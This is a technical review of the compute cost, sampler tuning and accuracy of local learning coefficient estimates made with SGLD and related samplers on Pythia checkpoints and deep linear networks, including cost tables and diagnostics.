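For Pythia-6.9B, sampling costs nearly forty times as much as storing the checkpoints for a month. If a developer had saved this model every 100 steps instead of every 1,000, the 1,430 checkpoints would take up about 20 TB and cost about $400 a month to keep. An estimate at every checkpoint would take 5,000 GPU-hours and cost $15,000. In 2023, researchers developing these methods expected storage to be the main cost of studying changes over training, though they regarded it as cheap. Storage is still cheap, and nobody can recover an unsaved checkpoint without repeating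 the training, so it can make sense to save many more checkpoints than anyone plans to sample.

The estimates don't depend on each other, so 154 GPUs could run them in parallel and finish the sweep in 3.5 hours. The four chains at each checkpoint are also independent, so 616 GPUs could finish in less than an hour, not counting the time to load the models. The steps within a chain have to run in order because each starts where the last one ended. Making the chains ten times longer would therefore increase the running time as well as the total compute, although a team could shorten the wait by splitting each batch across several GPUs.

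### Why small models cost relatively more

Because the cost per parameter and token is the same in sampling and in training, the size of the model cancels when we compare the two:

sampling compute ÷ training compute ≈ checkpoints × tokens per estimate ÷ training tokens.

The next table uses this ratio to compare published sampling budgets. The Pythia-6.9B row again supposes estimates at all 154 checkpoints.

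| Model | Chains × steps | Sequences × tokens per batch | Tokens per estimate | Checkpoints | Sampling ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression transformer, 52,000 parameters | 10 × 5,000 | 1,024 × 16 | 819 million | 190 | 76 |
| Two-layer language model, 3.4 million parameters | 20 × 200 | 100 × 1,024 | 410 million | 500 | 40 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4 × 100 | 32 × 2,048 | 26 million | 154 | 0.013 |

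Hoogland and colleagues trained the two-layer language model for 50,000 steps. Each LLC estimate took 20 chains of 200 steps with the same batch size as training. That is 4,000 steps, or 8% of the training run, so after 13 checkpoints they had used more compute on sampling than on training. The training took about 6 hours on an A100, an older data-centre GPU, and the LLC estimates took about 200, which is fairly close to the 240 hours the formula predicts for 500 checkpoints. A one-layer version of the model took about 125 hours.

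Estimation for the regression model used even more data relative to training. One estimate used 51 million sequences, compared with 128 million for the whole training run. This was still practical because the model is so small, and the estimates for a complete run took up to 72 CPU-hours.

Pythia-6.9B has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the two-layer language model, yet its projected sweep takes less than three times as many GPU-hours. This is partly because each Pythia estimate uses a sixteenth as many tokens and the sweep covers fewer checkpoints. The small model's computation also made poor use of its GPU, at around 6 trillion operations a second, although that GPU, an A100, is a slower chip than the one used for Pythia.

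By the same formula, sampling would take a smaller share of training compute for newer models, which train on far more data than Pythia did. With the same settings and 154 checkpoints, it would take about 0.03% for a model of any size trained on 15 trillion tokens, again assuming that chains of 100 steps are long enough. The share is small partly because the chains are so short, and the Pythia estimates used much less sampling than the same research community used on models a thousand times smaller.

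### One component at a time

Wang and colleagues tracked each of the two-layer language model's 16 heads separately. If each head's curve used the same number of chains, steps and checkpoints as the whole model's, the 16 curves would take up to 3,200 A100-hours in total. Measuring the loss on computer code as well as ordinary text would double that.

An estimate for one component takes less compute than one for the whole model, but the compute does not shrink in proportion to the component's size. A head in Pythia-1B has 2.1 million parameters, about 0.2% of the total, yet an estimate for it takes between a third and two thirds as much compute as one for the full model. To measure the effect of changing the head's parameters, the sampler still has to run the whole model forward, which takes 2 operations per parameter per token. It then has to carry the gradient back from the output to the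 head's layer, which adds almost nothing for a head in the last layer and about 2 more operations per parameter per token for one in the first. The sampler can skip nearly all of the remaining work, which is computing gradients for the frozen parameters.

The layers before the component don't change during sampling, so the program can reduce the compute further by calculating their outputs for a fixed set of inputs once and reusing them. Ji and colleagues did this in a set of measurements separate from their SGLD runs. By their compute formula, a component in the last of Pythia-1B's 16 layers took about an eleventh of the compute for one in the first. Averaged over all the layers, storing the earlier outputs saves a little under half of the compute.

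With the settings Urdshals and colleagues used for the whole model, running full-length chains for all 144 of Pythia-1B's heads and feed-forward blocks at 154 checkpoints would still take roughly 3,700 to 7,500 GPU-hours, compared with 78 for the whole model alone.

Ji and colleagues covered every component by making each estimate very small. They ran SGLD on two versions of a bracket-matching task at all 154 checkpoints, for the 144 components, the 16 complete layers and the full model. That makes

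2 × 154 × (144 + 16 + 1) = 49,588 estimates.

Each estimate used two chains and batches of eight 128-token strings. Each chain had 160 steps for a head or feed-forward block, 180 for a layer and 210 for the full model. An estimate for one head therefore processed about 328,000 tokens, one-eightieth as many as Urdshals and colleagues used for one estimate on a model of the same size.

The sweep took 16.1 million sampling steps and 16.5 billion tokens. That is about four times as many tokens as a whole-model sweep with the longer chains and contexts, and 5.5% of the number Pythia trained on. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the upper limit is about 10²⁰ operations, or 320 GPU-hours at the rate implied by the Pythia-6.9B figure. The true number is probably about half that, because most of the estimates were for single components. But the chains ran in 32-bit arithmetic on batches of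 only 1,024 tokens, which uses a GPU much less efficiently, so the sweep may well have taken more than 320 GPU-hours.

These estimates take little compute, but Ji and colleagues don't regard them as measurements of the local geometry. In the same work, they sampled seven components at six checkpoints with a more careful method, which computes the gradient on the full dataset and rejects some proposed moves to correct for numerical error. For each setting they ran four chains of 2,048 steps. If the dataset was the same 128 strings, the four chains together processed about 134 million tokens, about 400 times as many as an SGLD estimate for one head. Applying that budget to all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, for one task and one setting, would take about 3 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Pythia was trained on.

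### Fewer checkpoints and fewer chains

The simplest way to reduce compute is to skip checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues point out that if the checkpoints are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, their number grows only with the logarithm of the training length. Doubling the length of a run then adds a fixed number of estimates. For Pythia, one could use the 11 checkpoints up to step 512, then steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 128,000, and the final one. These 20 checkpoints would take 70 GPU-hours for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, instead of 539 for the full set.

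Such a wide spacing would miss short stages. In the two-layer language model, the stage in which the LLC estimate fell ran from step 6,500 to step 8,500, so it ended at only 1.3 times its starting step. To guarantee two checkpoints inside a stage of that relative length, each checkpoint must come at most about 14% later than the one before. Covering the whole run of 50,000 steps would then take roughly 80 checkpoints, or about 33 hours at 24 minutes each, instead of 200. Even then, two points are very few for telling a real fall from noise.

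A team can also sample checkpoints in two passes, first at wide spacing and then more densely wherever the curve bends. This works only if the intermediate checkpoints were saved, which is another reason to save more than the first pass needs. This method can also miss a dip that begins and ends between two first-pass checkpoints, because the coarse curve wouldn't show it.

Sampling compute falls in direct proportion to the number of chains. Hoogland and colleagues used fewer chains when they repeated the two-layer experiment with other random seeds. The estimates took about 2 TPU-hours per run (a TPU is Google's AI chip) and training took about 1.5, so the ratio of sampling to training fell from about 33 to a little over 1. These runs may also have covered fewer checkpoints, since even a single chain of 200 steps at each of 500 checkpoints would take twice as many steps as training. The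 first four stages still appeared in every run, so most of the original 200 hours seem to have been unnecessary for finding stage boundaries in this model.

Using fewer chains makes the estimate noisier. The random error of an average over independent chains falls with the square root of their number, so going from 20 chains to 5 doubles it. Hoogland and colleagues reduced the noise in their curves without extra compute by resetting the random number generator to the same seed at every checkpoint. The chains at different checkpoints then receive the same batches in the same order and the same sequence of noise. An unlucky batch shifts neighbouring estimates in a similar way, so much of the error cancels in the difference between them. In their regression model, this made the curve smoother without changing its overall shape. Reusing the seed doesn't make any single estimate more accurate,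 and a smooth curve can look more precise than it is because all its points share the remaining errors.

Smaller batches may also reduce compute. Hoogland and colleagues found that batch size had a negligible effect on the regression model's estimates over the range they tried. Where that holds, halving the batch size halves the GPU time per step, at least until the batches are too small to use the GPU fully.

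### Several measurements from the same draws

Once a chain has reached a parameter setting, measuring something else there costs only a forward pass. The main use of this is to break the LLC estimate down by input. For each input i, one computes

nβ × (mean loss on input i over the draws − loss on input i at the checkpoint).

The average of these values over a fixed set of inputs is the estimate for the whole set. The values show which inputs have a higher loss at parameters near the checkpoint than at the checkpoint itself, and which have almost the same loss.

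Suppose each of the four chains for Pythia-6.9B keeps its last ten steps, which gives 40 draws. Measuring the loss on 1,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens at every draw takes 82 million tokens of forward passes, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, as much as the sampling itself. This raises the total for the checkpoint from 3.5 hours to about 7. Running 1,000 separate estimates would take 3,500 hours.

Shared draws estimate a slightly different quantity than separate draws do. They come from a distribution that favours parameters with a low loss on the whole dataset, while the LLC for a single kind of input, such as computer code, requires draws that favour a low loss on that kind of input. An estimate from shared draws can also be negative for some inputs, because parameters with a higher average loss may have a lower loss on a few inputs.

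Susceptibilities, the related quantity that some of the newer studies estimate, reuse draws in a similar way. A susceptibility is the rate at which the average of some measured quantity would change if the data changed slightly. Suppose the change adds a small multiple of a function Δ to the loss. Differentiating the average under the localized posterior gives

susceptibility = −nβ × covariance of the measured quantity and Δ.

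Both can be calculated from existing draws, so one set of chains can be used for many possible changes to the data. But estimating a covariance takes more draws than estimating an average. With 40 independent draws, the estimate of a correlation whose true value is zero will typically be off by about 0.16, and successive steps of a chain are far from independent. Longer chains may therefore use up some of the compute saved by sharing draws.

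Draws for the whole model can't be reused for one head, because a component-restricted estimate keeps all the other parameters fixed. Draws from one checkpoint also can't be reused for the next, because each set is sampled from the region around its own checkpoint.

It also helps to choose the measurements before running the chains. Keeping 40 draws of Pythia-6.9B at 16 bits takes 552 GB per checkpoint, or 85 TB for all 154. Storing that for a month would cost about $1,700 at the price assumed above, slightly more than running the chains again.

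## How much does tuning the sampler add, and can settings be reused?

A thorough search for sampler settings can take nearly as much compute as estimating the coefficient at every checkpoint. Trying every combination of five step sizes, three inverse temperatures and three localization strengths at three checkpoints takes 135 estimates. At about 3.5 GPU-hours per estimate for Pythia-6.9B, that is 473 GPU-hours, compared with 539 for estimates at all 154 checkpoints. A staged search can reduce this to about 100 GPU-hours. Researchers usually keep the same settings for the whole training run, but they have to repeat at least part of the search for a new model size.

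Published compute budgets tend to omit tuning. Urdshals and colleagues credit one author with the initial sweeps over settings but don't report how many runs these took. In notes to an early version of its software, Timaeus called LLC estimation "more of an art than a science".

### Finding the step size

In Lau and colleagues' experience, the step size matters more than any other setting. The three-direction loss from earlier shows why, because we can calculate what a chain would return for it. With nβ at 30 and γ at 300, a perfect sampler would return 0.500. The table shows the expected result of a 100-step chain that averages its last ten losses.

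| Step size | Expected estimate | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 0.00001 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| 0.0003 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 0.001 | 2.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.002 | Diverges | 0.00 |

At the smallest step size, the chain has barely left the checkpoint after 100 steps, and at the largest, it diverges along the steep direction. Both failures are easy to spot. A step size of 0.001 is more likely to mislead, because the estimate is five times too high even though the chain doesn't diverge, its loss levels off, and repeated chains would agree with each other.

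The last column catches this error. It comes from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which corrects numerical errors by accepting or rejecting each proposed step. The acceptance probability for a step from w to w′ is

min( 1, π(w′) q(w | w′) / [π(w) q(w′ | w)] ),

where π is the density of the localized posterior and q(w′ | w) is the density with which the sampler proposes w′ from w. As the step size shrinks, this probability approaches 1. SGLD takes every step regardless, so Lau and colleagues calculate the probability only as a diagnostic, and suggest doing so on about one step in twenty to save compute.

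They recommend a step size that gives an average acceptance between 0.90 and 0.95. They also say to increase the step size when acceptance is too low and decrease it when acceptance is too high, which must be a mistake, since smaller steps reduce numerical error. In the toy example, a step size of 0.0003 falls inside the recommended range but gives an estimate 30% too high. A real network has many steep directions, and the errors in all of them lower a single acceptance probability, so the same acceptance implies a smaller error in each direction. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps is still a useful check. If the estimate falls, the original step size was too large.

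Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025) propose a version of SGLD that adjusts its step size as it runs, typically according to the size of the local gradient. They developed it for Bayesian neural networks. If it worked for LLC estimation, researchers might no longer need to tune the step size, but they would still have to choose nβ and γ.

### Choosing the inverse temperature and localization

Diagnostics can show whether a chain is likely to have reached the correct average loss for given values of nβ and γ, but not which values to use, because these settings define the distribution that the chain samples. In the toy example, changing them moved the estimate from 0.255 to 0.984 even with a perfect sampler.

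The only value of β with a theoretical basis, 1/log n, is ambiguous in practice because n depends on what counts as an example. A batch in Urdshals and colleagues' work contains 32 sequences, or 65,536 tokens. Counting sequences would give an nβ of about 9, while counting tokens would give about 5,900. They used an nβ of 30, which corresponds to about 150 examples. They found the theoretical β too small for stable estimates, so they were probably counting sequences. Ji and colleagues instead counted the 5,475 positions where their model had to predict a closing bracket, which gave an nβ of 636.

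A reasonable approach is to use the highest ratio of nβ to γ at which the chain still settles within the available compute. When chains diverge or wander into regions of lower loss, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, lowering the step size and running longer chains. Urdshals and colleagues used a γ of 300 with short chains, which suggests that a limited compute budget can require a γ far above that range.

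### A tuning procedure

The published advice and the calculations above lead to a procedure like this.

1. Choose an early, a middle and a late checkpoint, so that the settings have to work across the changes of training.
2. At one of them, run a single short chain for each candidate setting. Timaeus' *devinterp package*, an earlier version of its software, has a sweep tool that tries eight step sizes between 0.000001 and 0.01 by default, each with eight values of β.
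3. Discard settings that diverge, then run several full chains for the remaining ones and plot the loss at every step. The loss should rise from the checkpoint's value and level off. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate.
4. Check the acceptance probability and the spread between chains.
5. Investigate negative estimates. If the checkpoint isn't near a minimum, the problem lies in the loss and no step size will fix it.
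6. Run the best setting for several times the planned number of steps. If the estimate changes by more than the spread between chains, the planned chains are too short.
7. Test the chosen setting at the other calibration checkpoints, then fix it for the whole sweep.

The current version of the *DevInterp* software (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026) returns a separate estimate for each chain and the full loss trace. Researchers can therefore try different burn-in lengths on a finished run instead of including burn-in in the grid. They can also see how noisy the result would have been with fewer chains.

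R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision as the chains' correlated draws. Ji and colleagues required an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size of at least 400 for their most careful sampler.

The Pythia-6.9B estimates could hardly meet that standard. Four chains of 100 steps visit only 400 parameter settings, and each is close to the one before it. In the toy example, with a step size of 0.0001, the shallow direction yields about one independent draw every 60 steps, so 400 independent draws would take about 24,000 steps.

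Agreement between chains can also mislead. SGLD chains all start at the checkpoint, so chains that have hardly moved will agree closely on an estimate that is far too low. Ji and colleagues started each chain of one careful sampler from its own random point, which makes agreement more informative. Even careful sampling failed their tests in 225 of 630 cases, across the 15 combinations of settings in their study of seven components. Many of the failures came at high inverse temperatures, where the steep directions forced small steps and the chain explored the other directions slowly.

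Researchers should use these diagnostics to decide when to end the search. If researchers keep adjusting the settings until the curve shows the stages they expected, the curve is no longer evidence for those stages. For their main measurements of local geometry, Ji and colleagues chose settings at six checkpoints and calculated their statistics from the other 148.

### What happens when the chain has not settled

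In their large SGLD sweep, Ji and colleagues averaged the loss over every step of each chain, including the initial climb. They then recalculated the estimates from only the last 60 draws, using 20,654 saved traces for single heads and feed-forward blocks. Estimates originally above 0.1 rose by a median factor of 1.89. The ranking of the components at each checkpoint hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two versions. But the loss was still rising within those last 60 draws in 90.5% of cases.

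The factor of 1.89 is about what chains that are still moving away from the checkpoint would produce. If neither the loss nor the pull has much effect yet, the chain is a random walk, and its average squared distance from the checkpoint grows in proportion to the number of steps. A quadratic loss would then exceed its value at the checkpoint by 1.63 times as much, on average, over the last 60 of 160 steps as over all 160. For a quartic loss, the ratio would be 2.02.

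When a chain is this far from settling, the step size and chain length directly determine the answer. For a quadratic loss, the all-step average from a chain of S steps gives approximately

estimate ≈ nβ × η × (S − 1)/4 × total curvature.

This is the early-time limit of a formula that Ji and colleagues derive. Doubling the step size or the number of steps roughly doubles the estimate, while γ has almost no effect. They used a step size of 0.000025 for heads and 0.000015 for feed-forward blocks, so by this formula a head would get an estimate 1.67 times that of a feed-forward block with the same total curvature. The stable ranking shows that the choice of averaging window matters little for comparing components, but the estimates still depend on the other settings. Ji and colleagues treat them as responses to a finite run of sampling.

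### What the search costs

The next table lists the compute needed for several searches on Pythia-6.9B. The 45 settings are the combinations of five step sizes, three values of nβ and three of γ. A full estimate uses four chains of 100 steps.

| Search | GPU-hours | Share of the full sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 45 settings, three checkpoints, full estimates | 473 | 88% |
| 45 settings, three checkpoints, chains half as long | 236 | 44% |
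| 64 settings (eight step sizes by eight β), one checkpoint | 224 | 42% |
| 45 settings, one checkpoint, full estimates | 158 | 29% |
| 45 settings, one checkpoint, one chain each | 39 | 7% |
| Staged search | 97 | 18% |

The staged search starts with a single 25-step chain for each of the 45 settings at one checkpoint, which takes about 10 GPU-hours. It then runs full estimates for the five most promising settings at all three checkpoints, using 52.5 GPU-hours. Finally, it runs one estimate with the final setting and chains ten times as long, using another 35 GPU-hours.

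That long run is the part least worth cutting. Short chains can rule out step sizes that diverge, but they can't show whether the loss will level off later. Choosing settings by short chains alone also favours those that settle quickly, such as ones with a strong pull. If every estimate needs ten times as many steps, the sweep will take 5,390 GPU-hours instead of 539, and a long run on one checkpoint can show this before all 154 are sampled.

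The grid also contains some repetition. If the values are 10, 30 and 90 for nβ, and 100, 300 and 900 for γ, the nine combinations have only five different ratios of γ to nβ, and only the ratio matters for a quadratic loss. Testing each ratio once would reduce the full search from 135 estimates to 75, or 263 GPU-hours. This is less reliable for a real network, where the loss isn't exactly quadratic and a larger nβ also amplifies the error from using small batches.

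Tuning adds relatively little compute when a team can reuse the settings. Lau and colleagues calibrated once for each group of image-classifier experiments. One group covered five learning rates, five random seeds and about 30 checkpoints per run, so one calibration was enough for roughly 750 estimates. But for a one-off study of a large model, the full grid would nearly double the total compute.

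### One setting for a whole training run

Researchers keep the sampler settings fixed across checkpoints because a change of settings could look like a change in the model. Urdshals and colleagues did this for each Pythia model, explicitly hypothesizing that the effect of the inverse temperature doesn't distort comparisons between checkpoints.

The hypothesis can fail when the curvature of the loss changes. Ji and colleagues measured total curvature for each component of Pythia-1B on the bracket task and found that it fell by a median factor of 9.4, then rose again late in training. In the three-direction example, dividing both curvatures by 9.4 lowers the estimate from 0.500 to 0.263 at the same settings. The true LLC stays at 1 because the data still constrain the same number of directions, so a plot across checkpoints would show a large but false drop in complexity. The bracket measurements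 cover single components on one narrow task, so the effect on whole-model estimates for ordinary text could be smaller or larger.

Changing curvature also affects the sampler's stability. In the example, the chain diverges at step sizes above about 0.0065 at the flatter checkpoint and above 0.0012 at the steeper one, so a step size of 0.003 tuned at the flatter checkpoint would make the chain diverge at the steeper one. The calibration checkpoints should therefore include the one with the highest curvature, which sets the largest safe step size, and the one with the lowest, where chains need the most steps to settle.

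Growing weights cause a different problem, because a constant γ doesn't mean a constant relative disturbance. With γ at 300, an otherwise free parameter varies by about 0.058 in either direction, which is a large change for a weight of 0.02 and a small one for a weight of 1. Ji and colleagues measured curvature both in fixed units and in units that follow the size of the weights at each checkpoint. Either is a legitimate way to describe the same head, but the results can differ greatly. For one attention head in the second-last layer, curvature in fixed units was 0.048 at the start of training and 0.050 at the end. In units of the current weights, it rose about fiftyfold, from about 0.001 to 0.050.

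Evidence of this effect also appears in estimates and related tests. Urdshals and colleagues added random noise to Pythia's parameters and measured how much was needed to raise each checkpoint's loss by 0.5. When they scaled the noise to each parameter, checkpoints with higher LLC estimates mostly needed less, as expected. With noise of a fixed size, the pattern was more complicated, which they attribute to the changing size of the weights. Ji and colleagues compared their SGLD estimates over training with a measure of how well the model's activations encode the distance to the last unmatched bracket. The median correlation was 0.605 after they controlled for training time and loss, and 0.456 after they also controlled for weight size.

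Fixed settings can also produce isolated failures. Urdshals and colleagues got a very large estimate for Pythia-14M at step 90,000 and left that checkpoint out of most comparisons because they suspected unstable training. Their main method for rounding the model's parameters also failed there, which supports that explanation. Repeating such an estimate with a smaller step size takes little compute and tests whether the sampler caused the extreme value.

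A broader check is to repeat part of the curve with different settings. For Pythia-6.9B, 20 checkpoints at one alternative setting would take 70 GPU-hours. A rise or fall that appears under both settings is less likely to be an artefact of either. Ji and colleagues ran a related test on 18 components of the final Pythia-1B checkpoint, using a sampler that corrects its numerical errors. When they changed the inverse temperature or the size of the sampled region by a factor of two, the values changed almost in proportion, but the rankings still correlated with the originals at 0.975 or higher. This is encouraging for comparisons between components, but it doesn't test comparisons across training.

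### Carrying settings to other models and data

Urdshals and colleagues changed only the step size and the number of steps between Pythia models. The fourth column gives the step size predicted by scaling the 14-million-parameter model's step size in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. The last column gives the fraction of its final variance that a direction with no curvature would reach in plain SGLD.

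| Pythia model | Step size used | Steps | Step size from the rule | Share of final variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.001 | 200 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 31M | 0.0003 | 200 | 0.00045 | 100% |
| 70M | 0.0003 | 200 | 0.0002 | 100% |
| 160M | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.00009 | 100% |
| 410M | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.00003 | 100% |
| 1B | 0.00003 | 100 | 0.000014 | 59% |
| 1.4B | 0.00003 | 100 | 0.00001 | 59% |
| 2.8B | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.000005 | 26% |
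| 6.9B | 0.000003 | 100 | 0.000002 | 9% |

The rule gives values within a factor of about three of those used, so it could narrow the search for another model in this family. It doesn't seem to hold more generally. For deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues reduced the step size only 25-fold, from 0.0000005 to 0.00000002, while the number of parameters grew about 100,000-fold. They state that each model size needs its own tuning, and they increased the number of steps from 10,000 to 50,000 to compensate for the smaller step size. Even among networks of similar size, acceptance probabilities varied widely under a single shared setting.

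Preconditioning partly offsets the smaller step sizes on Pythia. If the overall gradient had the same length in both models, each parameter's gradient would be about 22 times smaller in the largest model (6.9 billion parameters) than in the smallest (14 million), and preconditioning would enlarge the steps by about that factor. But the chosen step size is 333 times smaller and the chain is half as long. Unless the gradients differ by much more than 22-fold, the largest model's chains explore less of their surroundings, and part of any difference between the two models' estimates may come from the sampler.

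Tuning on a small model takes little compute. On Pythia-160M, the full grid of 135 estimates would take around 23 GPU-hours, at about 10 minutes per estimate. The small model can help to choose nβ and γ, but the step size and chain length need new tests at the larger size. Lau and colleagues suggest that μ-parameterization might help in future. It scales a network's initial weights and learning rates with its width, so that settings found on a narrow network also work on a wide one.

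The effect of a setting can also change with the dataset. In their SGLD sweep, Ji and colleagues summed the loss only over positions where the next token was a closing bracket, but divided by the total number of positions. Closing brackets made up about a third of the positions, so an nβ of 1.77 had the same effect as 0.6 applied to the average loss per bracket. The same nβ would have a different effect on text with fewer brackets.

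Ji and colleagues also tried settings based on the reference software, with γ at 100 and nβ at 636 or 1,700, on six parts of Pythia-1B (including the full model) at four checkpoints. Depending on the settings, 21 to 24 of the 24 estimates were negative, because the chains in effect trained the model further on the small set of bracket strings. With a step size of 0.0001, the chains for the full model and the feed-forward blocks diverged. For a new 6.9-billion-parameter model, testing just three step sizes at three checkpoints would take about 32 GPU-hours, or 6% of the full sweep, and would catch such failures before they affected every point on the curve.

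## How accurate are the estimates where the true value is known?

In deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, LLC estimates follow the true values if the sampler is well tuned and runs for tens of thousands of steps. The order of the estimates is more robust than their size. For example, estimates made with a small step size can be too low but still rank the networks correctly. The evidence for nonlinear networks is weaker because researchers rarely have a true value to compare with.

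### A network whose LLC has a formula

Because a deep linear network only stacks matrix multiplications, it can compute no more than a single matrix could. But many combinations of layers have the same product, so the loss landscape has flat directions, as it does in other neural networks. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among the network's best solutions. If all N layers are d × d matrices and the target matrix has rank r (it maps onto r independent directions), the formula reduces to

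λ ≈ rd − r²/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N).

The exact value is higher than the formula's by at most N/16. A network with ten layers of width 1,000 has 10 million parameters, so a regular model of that size would have an LLC of 5 million. The formula gives 275,000 for a target of rank 0 and 443,750 for a target of rank 500. A single layer of the same width would have an LLC of 500,000 for either target, so adding layers lowers the LLC even though it adds parameters.

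The smallest case has two layers of width 1 and a target of zero. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, so the loss is (ab)². Within the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below ε wherever |ab| is below √ε. If |a| is less than √ε, every b qualifies, which gives an area of 4√ε. For larger |a|, b must lie within √ε/|a| of zero, and integrating over a adds 2√ε · log(1/ε). The total area is

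V(ε) = √ε · (4 + 2 log(1/ε)),

so λ is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2, as the formula predicts.

With nβ at 72,000 and γ at 1, the settings of the largest tests, even a perfect sampler would return about 0.425 here instead of 1/2. The logarithm causes the shortfall, and raising nβ a thousandfold only brings the estimate to 0.451. The effect is negligible in a large network with an LLC in the hundreds of thousands.

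With two layers of 2 × 2 matrices and a target of zero, the LLC depends on which solution the network has found.

| First layer | Second layer | Directions with curvature | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible | Zero | 4 | 2 |
| Rank 1 | Rank 1, cancels the first | 3 | 1.5 |
| Zero | Zero | 0 | 1.5 |

All three networks have eight parameters and output zero for every input. In the first, adjusting the second layer can change any of the product's four entries, so the data constrain four directions in parameter space. In the third, every second derivative of the loss is zero, so counting curved directions would give an LLC of 0. Aoyagi's formula gives the minimum LLC, 1.5, which is the wrong reference value for the first network.

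### Estimates up to 100 million parameters

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compares SGLD estimates with the values given by Aoyagi's formula on 545 random networks. Lau and colleagues present the same experiments, so the two papers count as one test.

| Approximate parameters | Layers | Widths | SGLD steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 10,000 | 99 |
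| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 50,000 | 54 |

The weights came from a normal distribution, and about half of the matrices were given a random lower rank. Each network produced its own training data from random inputs, so its parameters were an exact minimum of the loss. The sampler used the theoretical inverse temperature, a localization strength of 1 and batches of 500 examples.

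The estimates lie close to the theoretical values in all six size classes, though Furman and Lau plot the relative errors without giving an average. They also trained networks by gradient descent for 50,000 steps and estimated the LLC at the end point. The estimates remained accurate. This matters for real checkpoints, which come from training on the same data that the sampler later uses.

Larger networks were harder to sample reliably. Furman and Lau tuned the sampler once per size class, and some chains diverged. The largest class has only 54 networks, partly because of this divergence and partly because compute was limited. Low acceptance probabilities in some of the completed chains also suggest numerical problems. The reported accuracy therefore covers only completed runs, at settings that suited most networks in each size class.

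The 2 × 2 example illustrates another weakness of the comparison. Furman and Lau estimated the LLC at a random solution but compared the estimate with the lowest LLC of any solution. In a network with ten layers of width 1,000, suppose one layer has rank 500 and the others are invertible. The true LLC is 500,000, but the formula for the lowest LLC gives 443,750, so an estimate that matched the formula would be 11% too low. Furman and Lau expected such differences to be small but did not know whether they were.

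These tests take little compute despite their long chains, because each training example is a single vector. A chain of 50,000 steps processes 25 million examples, which takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations for a network with 100 million parameters. One estimate on Pythia-160M takes more than three times as much compute, even with chains of only 200 steps. Running each of the four chains for 50,000 steps on Pythia-6.9B would take about 1,750 GPU-hours per checkpoint.

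### Five samplers compared

Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed solutions whose exact LLC they could calculate. They started with matrices of zeros and ones, whose ranks are easy to count, then inserted random changes of coordinates between the layers to make the weights look realistic without changing the LLC.

The accuracy tests used two kinds of constructed solution. The most degenerate ones have the lowest possible LLC, which Aoyagi's formula gives directly, so tests on them could cover four size classes from 100,000 to 100 million parameters. For less degenerate solutions, calculating the LLC means solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited the networks to about 10,000 parameters.

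Hitchcock and Hoogland ran each sampler at a range of step sizes on randomly generated networks. They measured the average relative error, its spread across networks and the share of runs that failed numerically. Each estimate came from one chain of 50,000 steps, with a million training examples and the same batch size, localization strength and inverse temperature as in the earlier tests.

| Sampler | What it adds to SGLD | Large networks, most degenerate solutions | Small networks, less degenerate solutions |
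|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | – | Accurate only at step sizes where many runs fail | Accurate |
| RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD | A separate step size for each parameter | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes | Too high |
| AdamSGLD | Separate step sizes and an average of recent gradients | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes | Too high |
| SGHMC | Momentum with fixed friction | Accurate over a narrower range | Accurate |
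| SGNHT | Momentum with self-adjusting friction | Accurate over a narrower range | Accurate |

Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but the true LLC of a language model is unknown, so nobody can tell which step size is right. The main advantage of the RMSProp and Adam versions is that they are accurate over a wide range of step sizes, which makes them much safer to use. They also had the best combination of low average error and low spread. Their lead was clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and doubtful at 100,000.

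Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to Adam because its failures are easier to notice. Above a certain step size, RMSProp's estimates jump to many times the theoretical maximum of half the parameter count, and its loss trace has large spikes. Adam's estimates get worse gradually, with no clear sign of a problem in the loss trace.

RMSProp and Adam systematically overestimated the LLC of less degenerate solutions, which complicates this recommendation. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. Plain SGLD was accurate on those solutions but underestimated the LLC of the most degenerate ones. Both patterns would exaggerate a fall in the LLC if a network became more degenerate during training. On small networks, the two momentum methods did best across both kinds of solution. Nobody has tested whether that holds for less degenerate solutions in large networks, because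 their exact LLC is too hard to calculate.

The benchmark's RMSProp code also differs from the original algorithm in two ways. It omits the correction term Γ, though the good results suggest that this did little harm over long chains. It also starts the running average of squared gradients at 1 instead of 0. With the usual decay rate of 0.99, that starting value still has a weight of 37% after 100 steps. If the squared gradients are much smaller than 1, the starting value dominates and all parameters get nearly the same step size, so a very short chain would behave much like plain SGLD and lose most of the benefit the benchmark measured.

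### The right order without the right values

If three networks have true LLCs of 100, 200 and 300, estimates of 40, 80 and 120 are all 60% too low but in the right order. In a study of checkpoints, the right order is usually enough to show whether the LLC rose or fell, so Hitchcock and Hoogland also calculated the share of all network pairs that a sampler ranked correctly.

RMSProp and Adam again did best in the larger size classes, with good rankings over a wider range of step sizes. Their rankings also became reliable at smaller step sizes than their estimated values did. This fits with the fact that short or slow chains tend to make all the estimates too low, which leaves their order mostly intact.

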